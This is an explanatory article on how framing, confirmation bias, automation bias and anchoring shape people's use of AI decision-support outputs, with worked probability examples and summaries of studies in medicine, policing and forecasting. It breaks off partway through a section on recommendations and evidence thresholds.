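# Framing effects and confirmation bias in the use of AI decision support

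## Decision-support systems, framing and confirmation bias

A decision-support system is software that gives information, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. That person, the operator, may be a physician reading a scan, a bank employee reviewing a loan application, a judge looking at a risk score, or someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash. The operator usually has an opinion already and rarely sees the system's calculation. Instead, the operator receives a sentence, a percentage, a colour or a spoken recommendation, in a form that a designer chose from several possible ones.

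The framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how information is presented, when the information itself stays the same. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust or weight information more because it fits an existing belief. Psychologists described both well before the current generation of AI systems, mostly in experiments without any machine.

Decision-support systems are now in ordinary use. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the French data protection authority, describes two of them. Banks in Germany receive a creditworthiness score from the company SCHUFA, and judges in the United States often consult COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, when deciding on pretrial release. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the public increasingly take their symptoms to AI symptom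 checkers. General-purpose chatbots reach far more people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users and are used in fields including healthcare, research and education.

A system's advice can become the decision in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that the SCHUFA score amounted to a fully automated decision. Bank employees formally made the final decision but, as Barot recounts, they systematically relied on the score.

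### One case, from score to decision

Suppose a hospital physician sees a patient with a cough and a fever, suspects bronchitis, and orders a chest X-ray. A model trained on earlier X-rays converts the image into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.30, which its developers intend as the probability of pneumonia. So far, neither the wording of the output nor the physician's opinion has affected the result.

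The interface then presents the 0.30 in a readable form. It could show "30% probability of pneumonia" or "70% probability of no pneumonia", which carry the same information. It could also show an amber bar, or a red flag if the designer has set the alarm threshold at 0.25, or nothing if the threshold is 0.35. A flag carries less information than the number because 0.30 and 0.95 would produce the same flag, so a different reaction to a flag and to a percentage is not necessarily a pure framing effect. All of these outputs are descriptive, meaning that they report a finding or a risk and leave the action to the operator. A prescriptive output, such as "Start antibiotics", names the action to take.

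If the physician already suspects bronchitis when she reads the screen, that prior belief can affect which part of the X-ray she looks at again, whether a 30% probability of pneumonia strikes her as "unlikely, as I thought" or "too high to ignore", and what she remembers of the system's earlier hits and misses. Her action also depends on her evidence threshold, meaning how much evidence she requires before she says that pneumonia is present. A frame could in principle change her estimate of the probability, her threshold, or both.

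Early opinions of this kind are normal in medicine. *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature (Nickerson, 1998), cites research in which diagnosticians settled on one or a few hypotheses very early in a consultation. These early opinions can also be badly calibrated. In one study cited in the review, physicians at a walk-in clinic estimated the probability of pneumonia from the patient's history and a physical examination. Only about 20% of the patients they gave a probability between 80% and 90% had pneumonia on the X-ray. Confirmation bias is one of several possible causes of this overconfidence.

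### The framing effect

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the standard demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 respondents to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of the respondents, 72% chose A and 28% chose B.

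Another 155 respondents read the same story with the programs described by deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Programs C and D were equivalent to A and B respectively, but this time 22% chose the certain option, C, and 78% chose the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost adds a little less than the one before. A later version of the theory, which Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, sets out, gives the value of a gain as its size raised to the power 0.88. On that curve saving 600 people is worth about 2.63 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance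 of it is worth only 0.88 of the sure rescue, and the sure rescue wins. For losses the same exponent makes 600 deaths about 1.43 times as bad as 400. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is then about 0.95 as bad as 400 certain deaths, and the gamble wins. (The sketch takes the probabilities at face value. The full theory also has people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which pushes in the same direction.)

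The finding has held up. Kühberger puts the effect in problems of this type at about 0.60 standard deviations, and reports a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect of nearly the same size. In an earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 studies, people chose the sure option 63% of the time when it was framed as a gain and 41% of the time when it was framed as a loss. This shift is substantial, but many people would choose the same option under either frame.

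The cause of the effect is less settled. The sure option is described as either "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die", and each wording omits the other group. Kühberger notes that the effect disappeared when the political scientist James Druckman gave respondents both halves of the sure option. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested this more broadly, with 81 pairings of differently worded options. It found that the content of the descriptions explained much of the variation, but a considerable framing effect remained. So some of the apparent response to gains and losses is a response to what the description omits. This matters for interface design because a screen with room for one short line nearly always omits something.

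The disease problem is only one kind of framing. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, separated three kinds because earlier studies had used the word for different manipulations and obtained mixed results:

- **Risky choice framing** describes options that differ in risk as gains or as losses, and changes the willingness to take a risk. The disease problem belongs here.
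- **Attribute framing** describes a single property in positive or negative terms, and changes how people evaluate the thing that has it. People rate ground beef as better tasting and less greasy when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat", an example that *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* recounts.
- **Goal framing** stresses either the benefits of doing something or the cost of failing to do it, and changes how persuasive a message is.

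The hospital screen could involve any of the three types of framing. Showing "30% pneumonia" rather than "70% no pneumonia" is attribute framing. Saying "treatment now prevents complications" rather than "delay risks complications" is goal framing. Risky choice framing would arise if the system described two treatments, one with a certain result and one with an uncertain result, in terms of patients saved or patients lost.

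The evidence for the three kinds of framing is uneven, and a result for one should not be applied to another. Goal framing appears to have a weak effect. *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of messages encouraging people to get checked for disease, found a difference in persuasiveness equivalent to a correlation of only 0.04. Attribute framing looks reliable, but Kühberger knew of just one meta-analysis, on food. In that analysis, framing shifted attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but intentions by only 0.05. This difference matters for decision support because a frame that makes a finding feel more worrying may not change what the operator does.

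All three kinds of framing depend on the two versions being equivalent. Communication researchers also study emphasis framing, which highlights one relevant consideration over another, for instance when a politician presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. Much of what an interface does, such as showing a red bar or putting one risk factor in bold, is closer to emphasis framing, where a change of judgement is easier to defend. Deciding whether a given reaction is an error requires a separate test.

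### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, in Nickerson's sense, is "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". This excludes a defence lawyer who deliberately collects only the evidence for the client. People show the bias even for hypotheses in which they have no personal stake. His review opens with a definition that mentions seeking and interpreting evidence, and the body adds memory. Later authors, including Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, summarise the review under these three forms.

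*Biased search.* The psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tested only triplets that fit this guess, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is any three increasing numbers, every such test gets a yes and doesn't reveal that the guess is wrong. The physician does something similar if she asks the patient only questions that someone with bronchitis would answer yes to.

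*Biased interpretation.* John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a test. Viewers who believed she came from a wealthy background rated her above grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor one rated her below it. In an experiment closer to reading an X-ray, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people a blurred picture and sharpened it step by step. People who had formed a guess from the blur often kept it even when the picture was sharp enough for someone seeing it for the first time to name it correctly.

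In mock trials, jurors were more likely to remember a statement as part of the evidence if it fitted their verdict, even if nobody had made that statement at the trial. An operator with a low opinion of a system could similarly come to remember its record of failures as worse than it was.

Nickerson describes the interpretive form of confirmation bias more precisely using the likelihood ratio, P(D|H) / P(D|not H), which is the probability of an observation D if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. The further the ratio is from 1, the more informative the observation. People often consider only the numerator, P(D|H). Suppose the hospital's system flags 90% of patients with pneumonia but also 60% of patients without it. A physician who already suspects pneumonia sees the flag and considers only that the system catches 90% of cases. But the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or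 1.5, so if she thought pneumonia was as likely as not beforehand, the flag should raise her estimate only from 50% to 60%.

When the operator's prior belief is a stereotype about the person being assessed, the same tendency can produce selective adherence, in which the operator follows advice that matches the stereotype and overrides advice that does not.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

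Three other tendencies are easy to confuse with these two. One is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more broadly as over-reliance on an automated system, including when other information contradicts the output. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two resulting errors: omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which the operator obeys a wrong directive or warning without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

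Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no alert, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On another six events the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never did. The aided group still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 against 84. Students are easy to mislead on an unfamiliar task, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation bias in experts as well as novices.

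Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people forecasting tasks that included predicting the success of business students, and let them choose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found a modest average aversion (0.21 standard deviations) that varied with the domain and with how the AI was labelled.

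Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, and it can occur without trust in the number's source or a prior belief. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, say whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below that number, and then estimate the percentage. *Anchoring and Adjustment* reports that the median estimate was 45% after the wheel showed 65 and 25% after it showed 10.

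Order therefore matters in decision support. The physician can anchor on the system's figure if she sees it before looking at the X-ray, or on her own if she commits to one first. Researchers often measure the outcome as the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from an initial estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). A physician who starts at 10%, sees 30% and ends at 20% has a weight of 0.5, but that number alone does not show why she moved.

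To separate automation bias from confirmation bias, an observer has to look at disagreement. Return to the physician who believes that her patient has no pneumonia, and suppose that she is prone to just one tendency at a time:

| The screen shows | Automation bias | Confirmation bias | Algorithm aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia likely" | She switches to pneumonia | She keeps her diagnosis and finds fault with the output | She keeps her diagnosis because a machine produced the output |
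| "Pneumonia unlikely" | She keeps her diagnosis and stops checking | She keeps her diagnosis and stops checking | She keeps her diagnosis but draws little reassurance |

When the output contradicts a clinician's initial diagnosis, automation bias predicts that she will switch to the system's answer, while confirmation bias predicts that she will keep her own. When the output agrees with her, both predict that she will keep her diagnosis, so final diagnoses can't distinguish them. Confirmation bias and algorithm aversion are harder to distinguish when the output contradicts her, because both predict that she will keep her diagnosis. Cases where the output agrees with her can help if her confidence is recorded along with her diagnosis. If she welcomes the output when it supports her and dismisses it when it doesn't, that is evidence of confirmation bias.

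An error is also hardest to notice when the physician and the system agree. If the patient does have pneumonia but both judge it unlikely, the system's output gives the physician less reason to look again than she had before. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this false confirmation, a term they take from a study of pathologists.

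## When a reaction to wording or agreement is an error

Agreement is usually informative, though it can mislead, as it does in false confirmation. If two people examine an X-ray separately and both see pneumonia, pneumonia is more likely than if only one of them had seen it. The same is true if one of the readers is a machine. A physician who grows more confident because the system agrees with her may therefore be reasoning correctly. An observer cannot tell whether her reaction is biased without knowing how much more confident she should have become.

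### How much agreement is worth

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The physician answers correctly with probability p and the system with probability q. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to be wrong on the cases she gets wrong than on any others. With only two possible answers, they agree either because both are right, which has probability pq, or because both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance that she is right, given that they agree, is the first of these as a share of the total:

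P(right given agreement) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%. They therefore agree in 62% of cases, and she is right in 0.56/0.62, or about 90%, of those, so their agreement justifies a rise in her confidence from 70% to 90%.

The physician and the system disagree in the other 38% of cases. She alone is right in 14% of all cases and the system alone in 24%, so when they disagree, the probability that she is right is 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. If she remains 70% sure of her answer after the system disagrees, she is making an error that looks like confirmation bias.

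Overriding the system can still be correct, because the 0.7 is her average and she may have better grounds in a particular case. If she is 95% sure, and is right in 95% of the cases where she feels that sure, her chance of being right after the system disagrees is still 83%. This justification requires her confidence to be accurate, so the overconfident walk-in clinic physicians in Nickerson's review could not have used it.

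### Errors that the operator and the system share

Independence is a strong assumption. The physician and the system look at the same image, and a shadow that resembles pneumonia can fool both. A model trained on physicians' past diagnoses may also reproduce their mistakes. Suppose that she is still right 70% of the time and the system 80%, but that both are wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%:

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
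|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65% |
| Only the physician right | 14% | 5% |
| Only the system right | 24% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Her chance of being right after agreement | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Her chance of being right after disagreement | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Because the physician and the system share some errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that she is right, and their disagreement is stronger evidence that she is wrong. If she overlooks this, she will be 90% sure of her answer after agreement when she should be 81% sure, and 37% sure after disagreement when she should be 25% sure. To an observer, she gives too much weight to agreement and too little to disagreement, although she has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption. Overlooking shared errors is one form of this mistake, and the remedy is to tell her where the system fails rather than urge her to keep an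 open mind.

In this example, the physician is right to gain some confidence when the system agrees with her, however much their errors overlap. Even if she were wrong in every case where the system is wrong, she would be right in 78% of the cases where they agree. Agreement would give her no reason for more confidence if the system repeated her answer, because then they would agree whether she was right or not.

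Economists call the mistake of counting shared information twice correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who does not realise that a recommendation already takes account of key test results, and so counts those results again. In the paper's model, the human and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of information, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. When the overlap is low, even a person who ignores it benefits from the advice. At intermediate levels, advice from a weak AI makes this person's decisions worse than having no advice, and only a sufficiently capable AI makes up for the double counting. When the overlap is high, either the human or the AI should decide alone. A perfect reasoner would never lose by seeing extra information, since she could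 ignore it. These results are theoretical, and how much they matter in a given hospital depends on how large the overlap is there.

Some evidence suggests that radiologists make this mistake. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, summarise work by Agarwal and colleagues on how radiologists changed their beliefs about X-rays after AI advice. The best-fitting model of belief change assumed that radiologists ignored the dependence between their own information and the AI's, and implied that they gave the advice too little weight. In the pneumonia example, these two errors would partly cancel after agreement, because the first inflates the physician's confidence and the second limits it. After disagreement, both would leave her too attached to her own reading.

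### Rare conditions

When a condition is rare, a single accuracy figure doesn't show how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) uses the standard example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer, but only 1% of the women screened have the disease. Among 1,000 women, the test flags 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who do not. Only about 7% of those flagged have cancer, even though the test gives the correct result for 90% of all the women. People who take the 80% detection rate as the probability that a flagged woman has cancer show base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common the condition is.

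AI advice can reduce or worsen base-rate neglect. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. One version of the system was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if developers collected it during an outbreak. Participants who ignored base rates would name the three diseases about equally often, although colds are far more common. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. It also reinforced their neglect of base rates, which the balanced version helped to correct. Because the study used 46 lay participants and fictitious patients, it is better evidence that human bias and AI bias can combine than of how strongly they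 do so in a clinic.

### What a choice of wording can reveal

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that a framing effect is irrational only if the two descriptions are equivalent in two senses. They must be logically equivalent, meaning that each one guarantees that the other is true, as with "85% survive" and "15% die". They must also be information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. The usual case against framing effects is that people should respond to equivalent descriptions in the same way, but Sher and McKenzie argued that its notion of equivalence is incomplete because it includes only the first sense.

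A speaker's choice of words can carry information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe an experiment in which people were more likely to call a measuring cup filled to the halfway line "half empty" if it had previously been full. In another, people who had read about an outstanding research team were more likely to report its successes, and people who had read about a poor one were more likely to report its failures. So a doctor who says "85% survive" may be revealing that this rate is good compared with other treatments, and a patient who responds to the wording may be learning something true from it.

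Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Students rated a basketball player's value at an average of 4.93 out of 10 if he "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 if he "missed 60%". Other students read the same descriptions but estimated how well a typical player shoots. Their estimates averaged 42% after the "made" wording and 49% after the "missed" wording. Each student in a third group received one of these estimates as background, with a description saying that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. They rated him at 5.50 on average if the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". This group never saw a one-sided description, so the inference alone was enough to shift their ratings.

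If people use the frame to fill a gap in their knowledge, those who know more should react to it less. In a second experiment, 364 people rated a player whom a professional team might recruit. The wording of his free-throw record shifted ratings by 2.27 points among those who knew least about basketball and by a predicted 0.56 among those who knew most. Basketball knowledge made no difference to how the same people reacted to a framed medical treatment. In an unplanned analysis, greater basketball knowledge went with a smaller framing effect only among women; men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge. For decision support, this suggests that clinicians who know the typical value of a measurement have less reason to react to its wording than those who don't, and that general seniority may not help.

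The argument is weaker for problems like the one about the 600 people threatened by disease. McKenzie and colleagues concede that information leakage has not been established there. Both options carry the same frame, so it is unclear why a speaker who talks about lives saved would be hinting at the sure option in particular. They defend such choices differently, arguing that people's values are often too imprecise or conflicted to rank the two options. If neither option is better by a person's own values, choosing one under the first wording and the other under the second is inconsistent but not a mistake. That defence can apply to a choice between treatments, but not to an estimate of whether a patient has pneumonia, because whether the patient has it does not depend on anyone's values.

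Unlike a doctor's choice of words, an interface's fixed wording carries no information about a particular patient beyond the number it reports. Suppose a hospital's developers decided that every report would take the form "x% probability of pneumonia". The report would use the same words for a healthy patient and a dying one, so a physician who becomes more worried about a patient because the screen mentions pneumonia, rather than its absence, is making an error. She can learn something about the developers from the wording, such as that they considered pneumonia the thing to look for, but she learns it only once, not again with every patient.

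Wording can carry information when it varies with the case. If the software switches from "probability of no pneumonia" to "probability of pneumonia" at a cut-off that specialists chose, the switch shows where they think concern should begin. It is harder to judge whether the wording is informative when a language model composes a new sentence for each patient. Its training text came largely from human writers, so its choice of words may, like theirs, reflect how unusual a result is, but this would need testing for the particular model.

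People do not seem to adjust reliably when a speaker had no choice of wording. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 participants, using pairs of descriptions such as a "90% chance of winning" and a "10% chance of losing". The framing effect shrank consistently when they made the speaker a competitor instead of a collaborator, but only occasionally when they limited the speaker's freedom to choose the wording. If the same holds for software, operators will often react to fixed wording as though someone had chosen it for the case at hand, and telling them otherwise may not be enough to prevent this.

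### Measuring the reaction

The standard form of the weight on advice divides the change in the estimate by the distance between the initial estimate and the advice, but the result can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also set out a version that stays within those limits:

weight on advice = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

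For the physician who moved from 10% to 20% after seeing 30%, this again gives 0.5. But the absolute values discard the direction of movement. If she reacts against the system and drops from 10% to 0%, the formula gives 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25, as though she had moved a quarter of the way towards the system's estimate.

The best weight to give advice depends on how good the advice is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relates the standard measure to a simple rule for combining estimates. If the operator regards the advice as r times as precise as her own estimate, its weight is r/(1 + r). Equal precision gives a weight of 0.5, and four times the precision gives 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. That is too little if the adviser is independent and equally good, but it could be right if the adviser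 is worse.

Both versions of the measure become unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the physician starts at 29% and sees 30%, keeping her estimate gives a weight of 0 and moving one point gives a weight of 1. If she starts at 30% and stays there, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. This is a serious gap for research on confirmation bias, because advice that confirms her estimate may make her much more certain without changing it, so researchers have to measure her confidence separately.

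Judging whether agreement is an error also requires the person's estimate from before she saw the advice. Many workplaces show the case and the advice together. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that agreement is then ambiguous, because the person may have followed the AI or reached the same answer alone. A high rate of agreement is therefore not evidence of automation bias.

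For yes-or-no decisions, signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart from the evidence threshold. It uses the hit rate H, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the physician diagnoses with it, and the false alarm rate F, the share of patients without pneumonia whom she diagnoses with it. The function Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are:

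d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means that she distinguishes the two groups better. A negative c means that she readily says "pneumonia", and a positive c means that she demands more evidence. Three invented results show the difference:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Alarming wording | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Neutral wording, better system | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |

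The alarming wording raises the hit rate as much as the better system does, but it leaves her ability to distinguish the groups almost unchanged. She has only become readier to say yes. (The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally in both groups, and rates of exactly 0 or 1 need an adjustment because Z is then infinite.)

A lower threshold can make decisions better or worse. Suppose that 100 patients have pneumonia and 100 do not. With neutral wording, a clinician misses 20 cases and raises 20 false alarms. With alarming wording, she misses 10 and raises 34. If both errors are equally harmful, the alarming wording is slightly worse, with 44 errors against 40. If a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarming wording is better, because it reduces the total harm from 100 to 74. A shift in the decision threshold, c, therefore shows that wording changed behaviour,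 but an experimenter also needs to know how harmful each error is to judge whether decisions got worse.

### What an experiment must tell its participants

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, turned this concern into a general standard. Researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle. Participants need to know the possible outcomes, the available actions and how the researchers will score each combination. They also need the probability of each outcome, or enough information to calculate it from what they see. The researchers should then judge participants by the announced scoring rule and compare them with the best score achievable with the same information, so that taking an umbrella when the forecast made that the better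 bet doesn't count as a bad decision if the day stays dry.

One review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, this standard applied and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to meet the standard in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Another 4 were not described in enough detail to tell.

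One of their examples is an imaginary study in which a model that predicts delays helps people decide whether to book flights. Participants learn that the model is 80% accurate, but not how common delays are. Suppose that it correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. Its delay predictions are then right 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only 31% of the time if one in ten is. A participant who books despite a predicted delay may be ignoring good advice or may be sensibly assuming that most flights are on time, and the researchers can't tell which.

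The standard may seem too strict for experts, who bring their own knowledge of how common a disease is. Hullman and colleagues reply that a study that relies on this knowledge also tests whether participants' beliefs match the researchers' assumptions. They suggest recording each person's judgement before the advice appears and treating it as part of the available information. With enough cases, researchers can then count how often the person and the system are both wrong, a figure that had to be assumed in the pneumonia example. A study that doesn't meet the standard can still show that a wording or a system changed decisions if it randomly assigned participants to conditions.

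Kovach and colleagues studied how missing information about an AI system affects people's use of its advice. They showed 377 people in the United States photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Participants then received a message from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Half of them learned nothing about how the system worked or how often it was right. For these participants, no single revision is correct, because the answer depends on what they assume about the system's errors.

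Across 60,252 revisions, participants moved towards the recommendation by an average of 7 percentage points. They barely moved when it confirmed a strong opinion. When the recommendation was "Over 21", the average revision was indistinguishable from zero once the initial estimate exceeded about 62%. Participants moved most when the recommendation contradicted an opinion they had been nearly certain of. This is hard to reconcile with simple confirmation bias, even though a person at 95% has more room to move down than up. The pattern was similar in the half of participants who had received the system's accuracy and its rates of correct and incorrect recommendations.

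## How the wording of the output changes decisions

In Kovach and colleagues' study of faces, all participants received advice in the same short form. Other researchers have varied the form while keeping the underlying advice as constant as they could. The clearest contrast is between prescriptive and descriptive output.

### Recommendations and flags

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight summaries, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American,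 and whether it identified him as Muslim or didn't mention religion.

One group decided without any AI, and the other four received advice from a biased or an unbiased language model. The biased model suggested the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men, while the unbiased model suggested them equally often regardless of race or religion. Two of the four groups read a prescriptive output, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the other two read a descriptive one, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The descriptive version showed no flag in cases where the prescriptive version recommended medical help.

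Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means the man's identity made no difference. As a hypothetical example, if a clinician called the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would raise that to about 51% for African-American men in the same situation.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
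|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 0.72 | **1.54** | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 0.98 | **1.49** | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 | 0.89 | **1.55** | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.07 | **1.72** | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios in bold differ significantly from 1. Both clinicians and non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American and Muslim men when the AI gave biased recommendations, but not when it gave biased flags or when they had no AI. The clinicians' training did not visibly protect them from the biased recommendations.

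A significant result under one wording but not under another does not show that the two wordings have different effects. A rough comparison of the published confidence intervals supports a real difference for religion, among both clinicians and non-experts. The evidence is weaker for race. The clinicians' estimates were 1.54 (confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25) under one wording and 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) under the other, and these intervals overlap enough that chance could explain the gap.

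The effect of wording is clearer in a second analysis, which asked how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that the participant would call them:

| Effect of a suggestion to call the police (odds ratio) | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

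Every recommendation strongly affected decisions, but only the unbiased flag had a significant effect, and only on clinicians. So the flags seem to have prevented disparities largely because participants gave them little weight, and non-experts gave the unbiased flags about as little weight as the biased ones. A hospital that replaced recommendations with flags would reduce the harm from a bad model but also lose some of the benefit of a good one.

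The clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones, which hints that they were not ignoring flags in general. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. That explanation is a guess about one comparison, and the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline.

The two outputs also differ in content as well as wording. "You should call for police help" implies that the danger is great enough to justify the police, whereas a flag for "risk of violence" could mean a 10% risk or a 60% one. The absence of a flag is also a weaker message than an explicit recommendation to send medical help. The outputs are therefore not information equivalent, in Sher and McKenzie's terms, and a participant who reacts less to the flag may be reading it correctly. The experiment compares two designs that a hospital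 might choose between, but it cannot show how much of the difference in responses comes from the phrasing alone.

The materials had two other limits. First, the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, in phrases such as "he is a practicing Muslim", and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out prejudice that these cues did not. The finding that participants were unbiased without AI is therefore less secure than the finding that biased recommendations changed their decisions. The second limit is that the advice came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had made biased by fine-tuning it on only 2,000 short sentences. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but the difference matters less here because participants saw only a fixed sentence or a flag. A current model could also give reasons and answer objections,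 and the experiment did not test how people would respond to those.

### The judgements behind a descriptive output

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) only partly accepts a common argument for descriptive outputs, which is that they leave the value judgements to the operator. If a model labels a mole "potentially cancerous", the physician must still weigh the patient's circumstances to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But developers have already chosen what the model should detect, which patients' data to train it on and what standard of fairness, if any, it should meet. These choices, which the physician may know nothing about, affect which moles receive the label.

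*Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) describes a scale from 0 to 14 that the state's sentencing commission developed from eight factors, including age, gender and earlier arrests. For each score, judges could see the percentage of past offenders with that score who were arrested again within three years. This figure was purely descriptive, but it included new arrests for any crime, so an arrest for theft raised it as much as an arrest for assault. A judge who cares mainly about violence could read the percentage correctly and still mistake it for the rate of arrest for violent crime.

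Zeiser describes the result as a gap in attributability, meaning that the decision reflects values that the person making it never endorsed. The gap can exist even when the system is accurate. It is a matter of degree, and Zeiser notes that people who rely on scientific studies or on someone's testimony adopt other people's judgements in a similar way. The objection undermines the inference that an operator who reads a flag is deciding by her own values, but not the finding that flags produced smaller disparities than recommendations. The biased flags in the crisis-call experiment were descriptive, yet they were more likely to appear for African-American and Muslim men.

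### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

A recommendation can also change which errors people make without much changing how many they make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested for this with two signal detection measures, d′ (the ability to tell two kinds of case apart) and c (the evidence threshold). Their example is a forensic analyst searching thousands of files for a suspect, where a lower threshold would mean more false accusations.

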